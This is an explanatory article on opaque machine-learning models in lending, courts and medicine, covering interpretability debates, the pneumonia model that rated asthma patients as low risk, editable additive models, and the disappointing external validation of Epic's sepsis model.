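# Opaque learned algorithms in social use: trust, transfer to new settings, and control

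## What opacity is and which questions it raises

A learned algorithm, or model, is a procedure whose rules or numerical weights come from past data instead of from a programmer. Lenders use models to grade applicants, hospitals to pick out patients at risk, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare offices to choose whom to investigate. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that a given person cannot find out, or cannot understand, how the model reaches its results. Opacity was already a problem with a pneumonia model in the 1990s, and it was still a problem in 2026, when a US court ruled on humanities grants that officials had cancelled with the help of ChatGPT.

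Opacity matters because people act on the results. A doctor who reads a risk score has to decide whether it deserves trust. A hospital that buys a model built elsewhere needs to know whether it will keep working on different patients, a property researchers call transferability. Someone also needs control, the practical power to detect a wrong result and to stop, change or overturn it. The person whom the result affects may have part of that power, namely the ability to challenge the result and get it corrected, which is called contestability.

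### From past cases to a decision

Take a lender that wants to predict which borrowers will default. Its analysts gather records of past loans. Each record holds features, such as income, debts and the number of late payments, and also the target, the quantity that the analysts want to predict: here, whether the borrower defaulted. Logistic regression, a simple kind of model, turns the features into a probability:

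p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x is a feature, each w is the weight on that feature, and b is a constant. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that bring p as close as possible to the recorded outcomes, so that p is high for borrowers who defaulted and low for those who repaid. A neural network uses the same idea but passes the features through many layers of such sums, often with millions of weights, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of many others.

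A model with enough weights can match the records it was fitted to perfectly and still fail on new ones. Analysts therefore set aside a random part of the records before fitting and test the finished model on that part. This test only covers new cases from the same source. For a loan model, the held-out borrowers come from the same lender and the same years as the rest, and all of them got a loan, whereas the lender will use the model on everyone who applies.

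The model's output is a probability, and somebody still has to turn it into a decision. The lender picks a threshold, say 15%, and refuses applicants whose score lies above it. The records alone cannot settle where the threshold belongs, because that depends on how many good borrowers the lender is willing to turn away in order to avoid one bad one. Suppose the analysts try the threshold on 1,000 held-out borrowers and get these invented counts:

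| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score above the threshold) | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four common measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of true defaulters whom the model flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of repayers whom it leaves alone: 720/900, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of repayers whom it flags: 180/900, or 20%. It always equals one minus the specificity.
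- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who really defaulted: 80/260, or about 31%.

So a model that is 80% accurate (800 correct out of 1,000) is wrong about more than two thirds of the people it flags. A rule that flagged nobody would be 90% accurate. If a higher threshold led the model to flag 50 of the defaulters and 45 of the repayers, PPV would rise to about 53%, but the model would miss half the defaulters.

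PPV also depends on how common default is among the people the model assesses. If the model is used in a town where only 20 people in 1,000 default, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 80%, it flags 16 people who default and 196 who repay. Its PPV falls below 8%, although its weights have not changed.

Two other measures, AUC and calibration, don't need a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so an AUC of 0.85 would mean that the model scores the defaulter higher in 76,500 of them. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that about 30% of the people given a 30% risk default. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration. Halving all of a calibrated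 model's probabilities would make every stated risk too low, but the AUC would not change because the cases would stay in the same order.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

None of these measures requires anyone to know how the model works, and often few people do. Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, explained why in a 2016 article on how the machine "thinks", and later writers mostly start from her account. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates her view that opacity can come from deliberate secrecy by companies or states, from people's inability to read code, or from a mismatch between how learning algorithms operate at scale and how people reason.

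When a vendor sells a risk score to courts but keeps the formula as a trade secret, the score is opaque because of secrecy. The formula may fit on one page, and the vendor's engineers may understand it completely, but the defendant never sees it. Lack of expertise is another source of opacity. If a city publishes all the code behind its welfare model, a statistician can follow it, but most claimants can't. A third source is complexity. The builders of a neural network that grades medical scans can print out its tens of millions of weights and still be unable to say in ordinary terms why one scan scored higher than another. In Burrell's phrase, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025), the mathematics fails to meet "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

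Separating the sources of opacity is useful because they call for different remedies, which *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) describes. Secrecy protects intellectual property, and the companies and governments that benefit from it will resist giving it up. Education and independent experts who advise the people affected can reduce the lack of expertise. The main remedy for complexity is to choose a model that people can interpret, though it may be less accurate. A law that forces publication of the code therefore helps the defendant's expert witness but does very little for people affected by the neural network. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the oversight of AI by public institutions.

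Opacity caused by a lack of expertise is not sharply distinct from opacity caused by complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people who are competent to understand a model in principle may fail to do so in practice because it has too many connections and weights to go through. More training would not help them much.

### Kroll's objection

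In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the idea that any system is inscrutable by nature. He starts from the fact that people build a system for a purpose and have reasons for judging it fit for that purpose. Outsiders can ask for those reasons. They can study the design, including what the builders required, which alternatives they considered and why they dropped them. Or they can measure the system's inputs, outputs and effects on people, as auditors do. Neither kind of study requires anyone to follow the weights. Kroll calls it malpractice if an organisation cannot answer such questions because it ran learning software over data without thinking about what the result should capture.

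He addresses complexity in a footnote, where he observes that aviation systems are also complex but still come with robust guarantees of safety and performance.

A contrary view has become more common as models have grown. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), the opacity of large models is structural, and even full access to the weights may not reveal what produced a particular output. This conflicts with Kroll less than it seems to, because he grants that learned models are hard to understand as mechanisms but denies that governing them requires such understanding. He is persuasive on this point, since an auditor can establish that a lender wrongly flags one group twice as often as another without examining the model's internals.

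Kroll's comparison with aviation is weaker than he suggests. Aircraft engineers start from properties that must always hold and that they can test, for instance that moving a control in the cockpit always produces a certain response in the control surfaces. Nobody has written down an equally exact property for "a justified refusal of credit". And if opacity is a choice, the applicant did not make it, and she gains nothing from learning that the lender could have built a more open system. Kroll would accept this, since he thinks that inscrutability comes from unequal power between those who control a system and those who live with its results.

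### Why people ask for interpretation

Lipton (2016) noticed that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, he asks why anyone wants an explanation if testing can establish so much. He argues that the demand arises when performance on the test set fails to capture what matters in use. Every standard measure needs only the predictions and the true outcomes, so someone who has seen the results and still asks for an interpretation must care about something those measures omit. For example, an employer wants a hiring model to serve productivity, ethics and the law together, but cannot directly optimise for the last two.

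Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar diagnosis, which they call incompleteness and distinguish from uncertainty. Statisticians can quantify the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, whereas a goal left out of the problem's formulation creates a bias of unknown size. Their example is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. They see no need for explanation where mistakes have no serious consequences, or where the problem is well studied and practice has confirmed the solution, as with collision avoidance in aircraft.

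Lipton separates several aims that people conflate under the word "interpretability", including trust. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, then a good test result should be enough and interpretation adds nothing. But police who use a model to forecast crime may rightly trust its accuracy and still doubt that it accounts for racial bias in the records, or for its own effect when patrols keep returning to the same streets. Trust also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If it errs only where people also err, letting it decide makes the results no worse, but errors on cases that people find easy are a reason to keep a person in charge.

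Transferability is another aim. People carry skills into unfamiliar situations, while the usual random split tests a model only on data similar to its training data. Using a model can also destroy the pattern it relied on. The pneumonia model gave asthma patients a low risk of death because hospitals had treated them aggressively, and a hospital that acted on the score would have withdrawn that treatment. Credit scoring has a milder form of this problem. Lipton notes that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises her score without improving her ability to repay.

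By informativeness Lipton means help for a human decision-maker beyond the bare output. He compares a model to an adviser whom a doctoral student asks where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but the student then has nothing to combine with what she knows herself. A diagnosis model that displays similar past patients does better than this, even if the display reveals nothing of the model's inner workings. The same display would be of little use for the aim of fair decisions. Accuracy and AUC give little assurance that a score does not discriminate by race, so people who worry about discrimination ask to see the reasons. Lipton adds a condition for contestability: the explanation must make claims that could turn out to be false, and there must be some way to change the decision if they do. (He also lists causality, the hope that a model's associations will suggest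 causes for scientists to test.)

Interpretations of a model take two different forms. The first is transparency, an understanding of how the model works. In the strict sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through the whole calculation from the inputs and weights in reasonable time. A weaker sense requires only that each part have a plain meaning, and a still weaker one that the learning procedure be well understood. Lipton cautions that simple types of model are not automatically transparent. A reader can no more follow a linear model with thousands of features than a neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

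The other form is the post-hoc explanation, an account that another method, or the model itself, produces after the result. It may be a sentence of text, a set of similar cases, or a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image where changes would most affect the output. Some methods fit a small, readable model that imitates the large one on inputs similar to a single case. These methods leave the original model unchanged, so they do not reduce its predictive performance. However, the account may not match how the result arose. A saliency map can look very different after the image shifts by one pixel. A system that learns from human explanations can produce text that is plausible but unfaithful to how it reached the result. Lipton compares this to admissions officers who attribute a decision to a candidate's "leadership" when it was based on race or gender.

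### Trust and warranted trust

An unfaithful explanation can still make people feel confident, so we need to distinguish that feeling from the grounds for it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as an attitude of the user, so a user may trust a system that is not trustworthy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) adds that trust makes sense only where the user risks something, and only with respect to a "contract", meaning a specific behaviour the user expects of the model. For example, a loan officer may trust a score to rank local applicants but have no reason to trust it for a group that barely appeared in the training data.

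Their most instructive example is a model that does no better than chance on a two-way choice. If a user learns from an explanation that the model's errors are concentrated in one part of the population, the user knows when to rely on it, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%.

Trust in a model is warranted when people rely on it in proportion to the evidence that it works for the purpose and the people in question. They can trust it too much or too little. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) cites the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 as a case of too much trust. The pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. A doctor who ignores a well-tested alarm trusts it too little.

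Shen also gives the bluntest argument that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He distinguishes four levels of access to a model. A person may not know that it exists, may know but be able to run it only in a limited way, may be able to run it on any data she likes, or may also be able to see inside it. To judge whether a model will behave as its contract specifies, she needs evidence about its behaviour, which she can get by running it without seeing inside. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and heart patients gradually come to trust a pacemaker. Seeing inside is not enough either, at least for anything complicated. Engineers test large programs even after reading the code, and regulators want trials of a drug however good the theory behind it.

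Philosophers have reached the first half of this conclusion with a different argument. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, observes that laypeople reasonably defer to engineers and physicians whose reasoning they could not follow without years of training. She treats transparency as a stand-in for trustworthiness, so opaque AI may be acceptable where other means can establish that it is trustworthy. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes the same point using the example of a military system that has worked as intended under every condition its testers tried. By contrast, *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) holds that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe in a system and that opacity directly undermines that reason.

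As a general claim, this last position is hard to reconcile with the electrocardiogram. But Shen's argument is narrower than his title suggests. It applies only when someone can run the model at will and has clearly defined success. Patients, defendants and claimants are usually on the lowest two levels of his ladder. He concedes that inspecting the model's internals can help where the contract is vague or relevant test cases are scarce, because it can reveal a flaw that would otherwise take a great deal of data to find. Ross's comparison has a similar limit. A layperson who defers to a surgeon relies on licensing, a record of past operations and the threat of a lawsuit, and an opaque model deserves the same deference only if it has comparable backing.

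### What an explanation can settle

Much confusion about explanations comes from expecting one explanation to answer several questions. Kroll gives an example that separates these questions. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, since clothing correlates with income. If the model is made as transparent as possible, as a short sum of features with a visible weight on quality of clothing, anyone who asks how it works has a complete answer.

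An opaque model's weights alone do not show whether it treats people fairly. To find out, someone has to compare its results and errors across groups, and even that may not be enough. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, argue that a model can satisfy every standard fairness criterion in its outputs and still be unfair in its reasoning. For example, a lender's model could have equal approval and error rates for men and women but judge men by income and women by marital status. Outcome figures would not reveal this. An explanation might, if it is faithful to the model, but that cannot be assumed with post-hoc methods. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) reports that such methods are unreliable indicators of fairness and that some work better for certain groups than for others.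 They can also make a discriminatory model look fair, a practice known as fairwashing, which leaves the people it harms without usable grounds to contest the result.

Another question is whether anyone should use the model for this task. Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, object to the common argument that a system is trustworthy because it is explainable and that its use is therefore justified. They say that even a good explanation does not establish that using AI is justified, and that using a tool can be justified without one. In the clothing example, Kroll wants the lender to discard the model, however strong the correlation, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. The lender can see from the weight that clothing affects the score, but to decide whether it should, the lender has to ask what the score is for, who set its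 requirements, and what alternatives they rejected.

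## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the mid-1990s, physicians and computer scientists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted a model to help doctors decide which patients to admit and which to send home with antibiotics. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites figures showing that hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home. People with mild pneumonia are also usually more comfortable at home.

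In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The records came from 78 American hospitals and held 46 features per patient, such as age, blood pressure, a history of asthma and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died. The models included logistic regression, a neural network and a collection of if-then rules, and their error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

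The gap was wider on a second dataset. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose lead author had taken part in the project, reports an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression. On accuracy alone, the network was the obvious candidate for a clinical trial.

### The rule about asthma

The rules were less accurate, but people could read them. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the method. One program searched the records for rules such as "if the patient is under 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk". A second program chose among these rules based on how much worse it was to give a low-risk label to a patient who died than to give a high-risk label to one who survived.

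When rating a survivor high-risk counted as much as missing a death, the chosen rules labelled 98.9% of the test patients low-risk and were right about 90% of the time, barely better than labelling everyone low-risk. When a missed death counted thirty times as much, they labelled only 35% low-risk. Of those 1,521 patients, 15 died, about 1%, roughly the rate the doctors thought acceptable. Overall accuracy dropped to 45% because the rules now rated most survivors high-risk, but that was a much less serious mistake than missing a death.

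Caruana and colleagues recall that, on one of the datasets, the program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This surprised the team because doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The doctors concluded that the pattern was probably real, because hospitals tended to take asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

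This explanation was the doctors' judgement, and nobody seems to have tested it. The 2015 paper states it as fact, but Caruana qualifies it with "probably" in 2017. The 1995 and 1997 papers don't mention the asthma rule, so the story depends on what a participant recalled two decades later. The pattern is better established, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they fitted a new model to the old records.

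### How acting on a prediction can make it false

An invented example shows why a true pattern could be dangerous. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. All 100 went to intensive care, and 5 of them died. The other 900 got ordinary hospital care, and 99 of them died. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 asthma patients would have died if sent home. The hospital could not learn this from its records, because none of those patients were sent home.

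A model fitted to these records gives asthma patients a 5% risk of death and everyone else 11%. Both figures are correct for the care these patients received, and a test on held-out records from the same hospital would confirm them. If the hospital then sends home everyone whose predicted risk is below 6%, the asthma patients go home, and 20 of them die instead of the predicted 5. If analysts refit the model to the new records, it will give asthma patients a 20% risk, the hospital will return them to intensive care, and their death rate will fall back to 5%.

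Statisticians write Y₁ for the outcome a patient would have with a treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it. Here the treatment is intensive care, and the model has estimated P(Y₁ = death | asthma), which is 5%. To decide who can go home, a doctor needs P(Y₀ = death | asthma), which is 20%. Asthma and intensive care always occur together in the records, so no method of fitting can separate their effects. This problem is called confounding by treatment, and more records from the same hospital would not solve it.

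The researchers knew their data had this weakness. Ambrosino and colleagues called their two predictions "low risk" and "high risk", instead of "treat at home" and "admit", because every patient in the records had been in hospital. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption they had to make: a patient who is very unlikely to die in hospital is also very unlikely to die at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients if the doctors were right about them.

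An experiment that sent patients home at random would have tested the assumption, but Cooper and colleagues considered it unethical. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some received the model's advice. The advice would prove useful if it led those doctors to treat more patients at home than the other doctors did, and their patients did at least as well.

In the invented hospital, routine monitoring would expose the harm. If a model used asthma as its only feature, its AUC would fall from 0.53 on the original records to 0.46, worse than chance, once the asthma patients were sent home. But some models do harm without any such warning. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer,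 so it reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they lose the treatment. Yet fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Without it, these patients die even earlier, and the model separates them from the others at least as well as before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. They consider a treatment that a hospital used to give to everyone or to no one, and a model that now assigns it based on one yes-or-no feature. If the treatment helps everyone and the hospital now gives it only to patients with a good outlook, the AUC cannot fall after the change, even though, if everyone used to get the treatment, the patients who lose it are worse off. In simulations, the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients came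 to harm.

They also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it was useless for their decisions, because it changed no outcomes. A model's accuracy can even fall because it helped patients. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and the drugs work, the predicted risks will turn out too high. The proofs cover a highly simplified hospital, so they establish that accuracy after deployment can mislead, but not how often it does.

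### Why the team rejected the network

Caruana and colleagues assume that the neural network had also learned the asthma pattern, since it was more accurate than the rules. The team could have repaired this error by retraining the network without asthma patients, removing the asthma feature, or recording every asthma patient as a death. But it rejected the network because nobody could tell what else needed repair. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending pregnant women home. The team therefore preferred logistic regression. That model also gave asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

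This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the team could still have tested the network by giving it the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two risks. Doing this for all 46 features would probably have exposed the crudest errors, which fits Shen's argument that people can learn a lot about a model just by running it. Combinations of features are harder to check, because 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples.

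The group later returned to neural networks. The 2005 paper, which lists Caruana among its authors, uses a dataset of 2,287 patients that includes people treated at home. This is probably the dataset on which the network had clearly beaten logistic regression. A neural network again predicted best, and the paper concludes that seeking the highest possible predictive performance is important. Besides death, the outcome it predicted included severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure. This reduces the asthma problem, because a patient whom intensive care saves from respiratory failure no longer counts as a good outcome.

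### A model made of curves

By 2015 the choice between accuracy and readability looked less stark. Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 hospital records that the 1997 study had used, with the same 46 features, and fitted a generalized additive model with interactions, or GA2M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability p that the patient dies.
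- g is the link function, which converts p to a scale on which effects can be added up. For a yes-or-no outcome it is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
- β₀ is a baseline that is the same for all patients. If about 10% of patients die, it is roughly −2.2.
- fⱼ(xⱼ) is the curve for one feature. It gives the amount that each value of the feature adds to the risk score or takes away from it.
- fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) is the joint effect of two features, which a heat map can display. In the pneumonia model, for instance, cancer raises the risk most for the youngest patients.

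Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. In a GA2M the curves can bend, but the model still only adds up separate terms, so a reader can examine them one at a time. For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C whose other terms are all zero, age adds about 0.35 and the fever about 1. The total is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30% risk of death.

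A program fits the curves by building many small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by earlier ones. Caruana and colleagues repeated this on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation between them to draw error bars. The program then searched for pairs of features that explained some of the remaining error and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the final model had 56 terms. The explainable boosting machine is a version of GA2M. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) describes it as learning the curves by going through the features in turn. Amsterdam later used this class of model to score welfare applications.

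On the pneumonia test patients the models scored as follows:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (averages of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a method that adds models one after another) | 0.849 |
| Generalized additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The readable GA2M scores highest, though the differences are small. The comparison has no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that the network of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these records, which would put it level with GA2M. Part of GA2M's lead comes from fitting curves, where the logistic regression used age bands and other ranges that medical experts had drawn up by hand. When GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Results like these support the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should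 rely on transparent models.

A GA2M can still grow too large to read. Caruana and colleagues also fitted one to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It scored almost the same as LogitBoost (0.7833 against 0.7835), but it had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than the whole model.

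### Editing the asthma term

The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time the pattern appeared in its own graph. A medical expert can delete the asthma term, so that asthma has no effect, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. If the feverish 86-year-old has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value), his total is −1.15 and his risk is 24%. Deleting the term returns his risk to 30%, and changing it to +0.3 raises his risk to 37%. Neither edit changes the other terms. The program also centres each term on an average of zero, so removing one does not change the average risk score.

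Leaving asthma out before training would not have the same effect, because the model could recover part of the pattern from other features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. The 2015 paper still lists removing the feature as a way to repair the neural network. In his later lecture slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, however, Caruana advises analysts to keep suspect features in the model during training and edit their terms afterwards.

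The graphs raised the same suspicion about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, both of which lowered the predicted risk. Patients with these conditions may also get earlier and more aggressive treatment. In 2017 Caruana added heart disease to the list. The team had missed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule learner produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Caruana and colleagues wanted further investigation to confirm the suspicion before they edited these terms.

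Other graphs exposed faults in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. The database coded both normal and missing values as zero.

### Who can tell that a pattern is an error

Inspecting the model revealed the asthma pattern, but recognising it as an error required medical knowledge. On the graphs, asthma lowers risk just as youth does. The doctors questioned only asthma, because they already believed it was dangerous.

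When experts have no firm expectation of what a graph should show, they may only be able to guess at the explanation. The age curve jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity and health insurance at retirement might explain the first jump. The second might occur because doctors treat very old patients differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. The researchers warn against reading any of the curves as causal, since a curve can change when analysts add or remove other features.

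An expert may know that a term has the wrong sign without knowing how large it should be. In the invented hospital, asthma patients have a 20% risk of death at home. If the expert deletes the asthma term, the model gives them roughly the average risk of 10%, which is only half the true figure. To correct the term, she would need data on asthma patients who stayed at home, and there are none. Raising their predicted risk would also probably lower the model's AUC on the standard held-out test, because the asthma patients in that test went to intensive care too and mostly survived.

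Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Suppose a health insurer wants to forecast how many of its members will die of pneumonia next year. Members with asthma will continue to get intensive care, so 5% is the right figure for them and the edited model would predict too many deaths. Caruana says the original model is correct for actuarial use but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. The insurer can rely on the original model only as long as the forecast does not affect care. If the insurer stopped paying for intensive care because the predicted risk was low, it would make the same mistake as the hospital that sent asthma patients home.

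### Whether experts' edits improve a model

Editing has become easier since 2015. In *GAM Changer* (2021), Wang, Kale and colleagues built a tool that lets doctors change a model's curves on screen. In one example, a doctor replaces the pneumonia curve between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. The tool immediately shows how the edit changes performance and the characteristics of the patients affected, and keeps a history so doctors can record their reasons and undo edits. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how two physicians on the research team used the tool to edit models of sepsis and pneumonia risk, and reports the team's plans to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital. Doctors at two workshops liked an early version of the tool, but that isn't evidence that the edits were right.

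Recent work has extended the method to fields where experts can use physics to work out what a curve should look like. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an explainable boosting machine to search satellite images for overshooting tops, the domes that violent thunderstorms push above the surrounding cloud. People editing the model can change which combinations of image features count as a detection, a finer correction than a linear model allows. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) concerns ground that slides sideways in an earthquake. The researchers correct the curves of features whose physics they understand, without retraining the whole model. In the wind farm study, researchers train the most accurate model they can, then prune or extend it on an expert's advice, accepting that the result may be less accurate.

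*IDEA* (2026) directly measures how well experts can correct a model by editing it, though it studies a different kind of model. Its method converts the judgement of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, into a list of factors with numerical weights that people can edit. The researchers took 100 cases that the system had got wrong and asked experts to remove irrelevant factors or add missing ones. These edits corrected 38 of the errors. Giving the experts' advice to a language model as written instructions instead corrected only 12.

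The comparison suggests that experts can apply their knowledge more reliably by changing a weight than by describing the change in words. It does not establish that the edits improved the system overall, because the sample contained only cases the model had got wrong, so an edit could only help. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. An edit that corrects 38 of them but makes 5% of the 900 correct results wrong adds 45 new errors, raising the total to 107.

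A test on a fresh random sample would reveal such losses in many models, but it would not be enough for the pneumonia model, because the old records contain the pattern that the expert is trying to remove. The trial that Cooper and colleagues proposed in 1997 would be a better test, since it would compare how patients fare when their doctors have the model's advice and when they don't.

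## A commercial sepsis model in hospitals other than those it was built on

Intensive care hid how dangerous asthma was in the pneumonia records. Treatment also distorted the results of a model that hundreds of American hospitals use to detect sepsis. In this case, it made the model look more useful than it was. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first symptoms are vague and resemble those of other illnesses.

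Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model reads a patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and produces a score from 0 to 100. Doctors and nurses get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has set. Version 1 was a logistic regression that was fitted with a penalty to keep the weights small. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

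The model came with Epic's records software, which serves 54% of US patients by the company's own count, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). It spread quickly, and by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using a second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Epic figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues' *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026).

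### The first outside test

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, used version 1 but had supplied none of its training data, so it was suitable for an external validation, a test on patients from outside the places that supplied the training data. In 2021, about three years after the model's release, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They described it as the first independent one.

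The team took the scores from 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and checked which patients had met a definition of sepsis based on federal criteria. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7%. The AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents. Michigan used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Its PPV was 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

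Epic replied that the threshold was too low. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company's statement that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. This reply addresses only the false alarms. Raising the threshold could not have caught more of the 67% of sepsis patients whom the model missed, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic also calculated that the model would have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. That benefit could be real, but the model flagged about 6,900 stays, or roughly 38 for each of those patients.

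### Alerts that followed the doctors

Singh traced the gap between the two AUCs to what Epic had trained its model to predict. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the developers counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. They also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh thought Epic had measured something that mattered less to hospitals and patients, but he did not accuse it of miscalculating.

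The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which made this worse. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics. At 2:20 the model receives the order and its score rises above the threshold. At 4 p.m. the patient's test results meet the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation counts this as a correct warning 100 minutes ahead, but the doctor has learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

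In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much version 1's performance depended on such late information. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan and calculated its performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that doctors had begun to act. Lactate is a substance that rises in the blood when organs lack oxygen.

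| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

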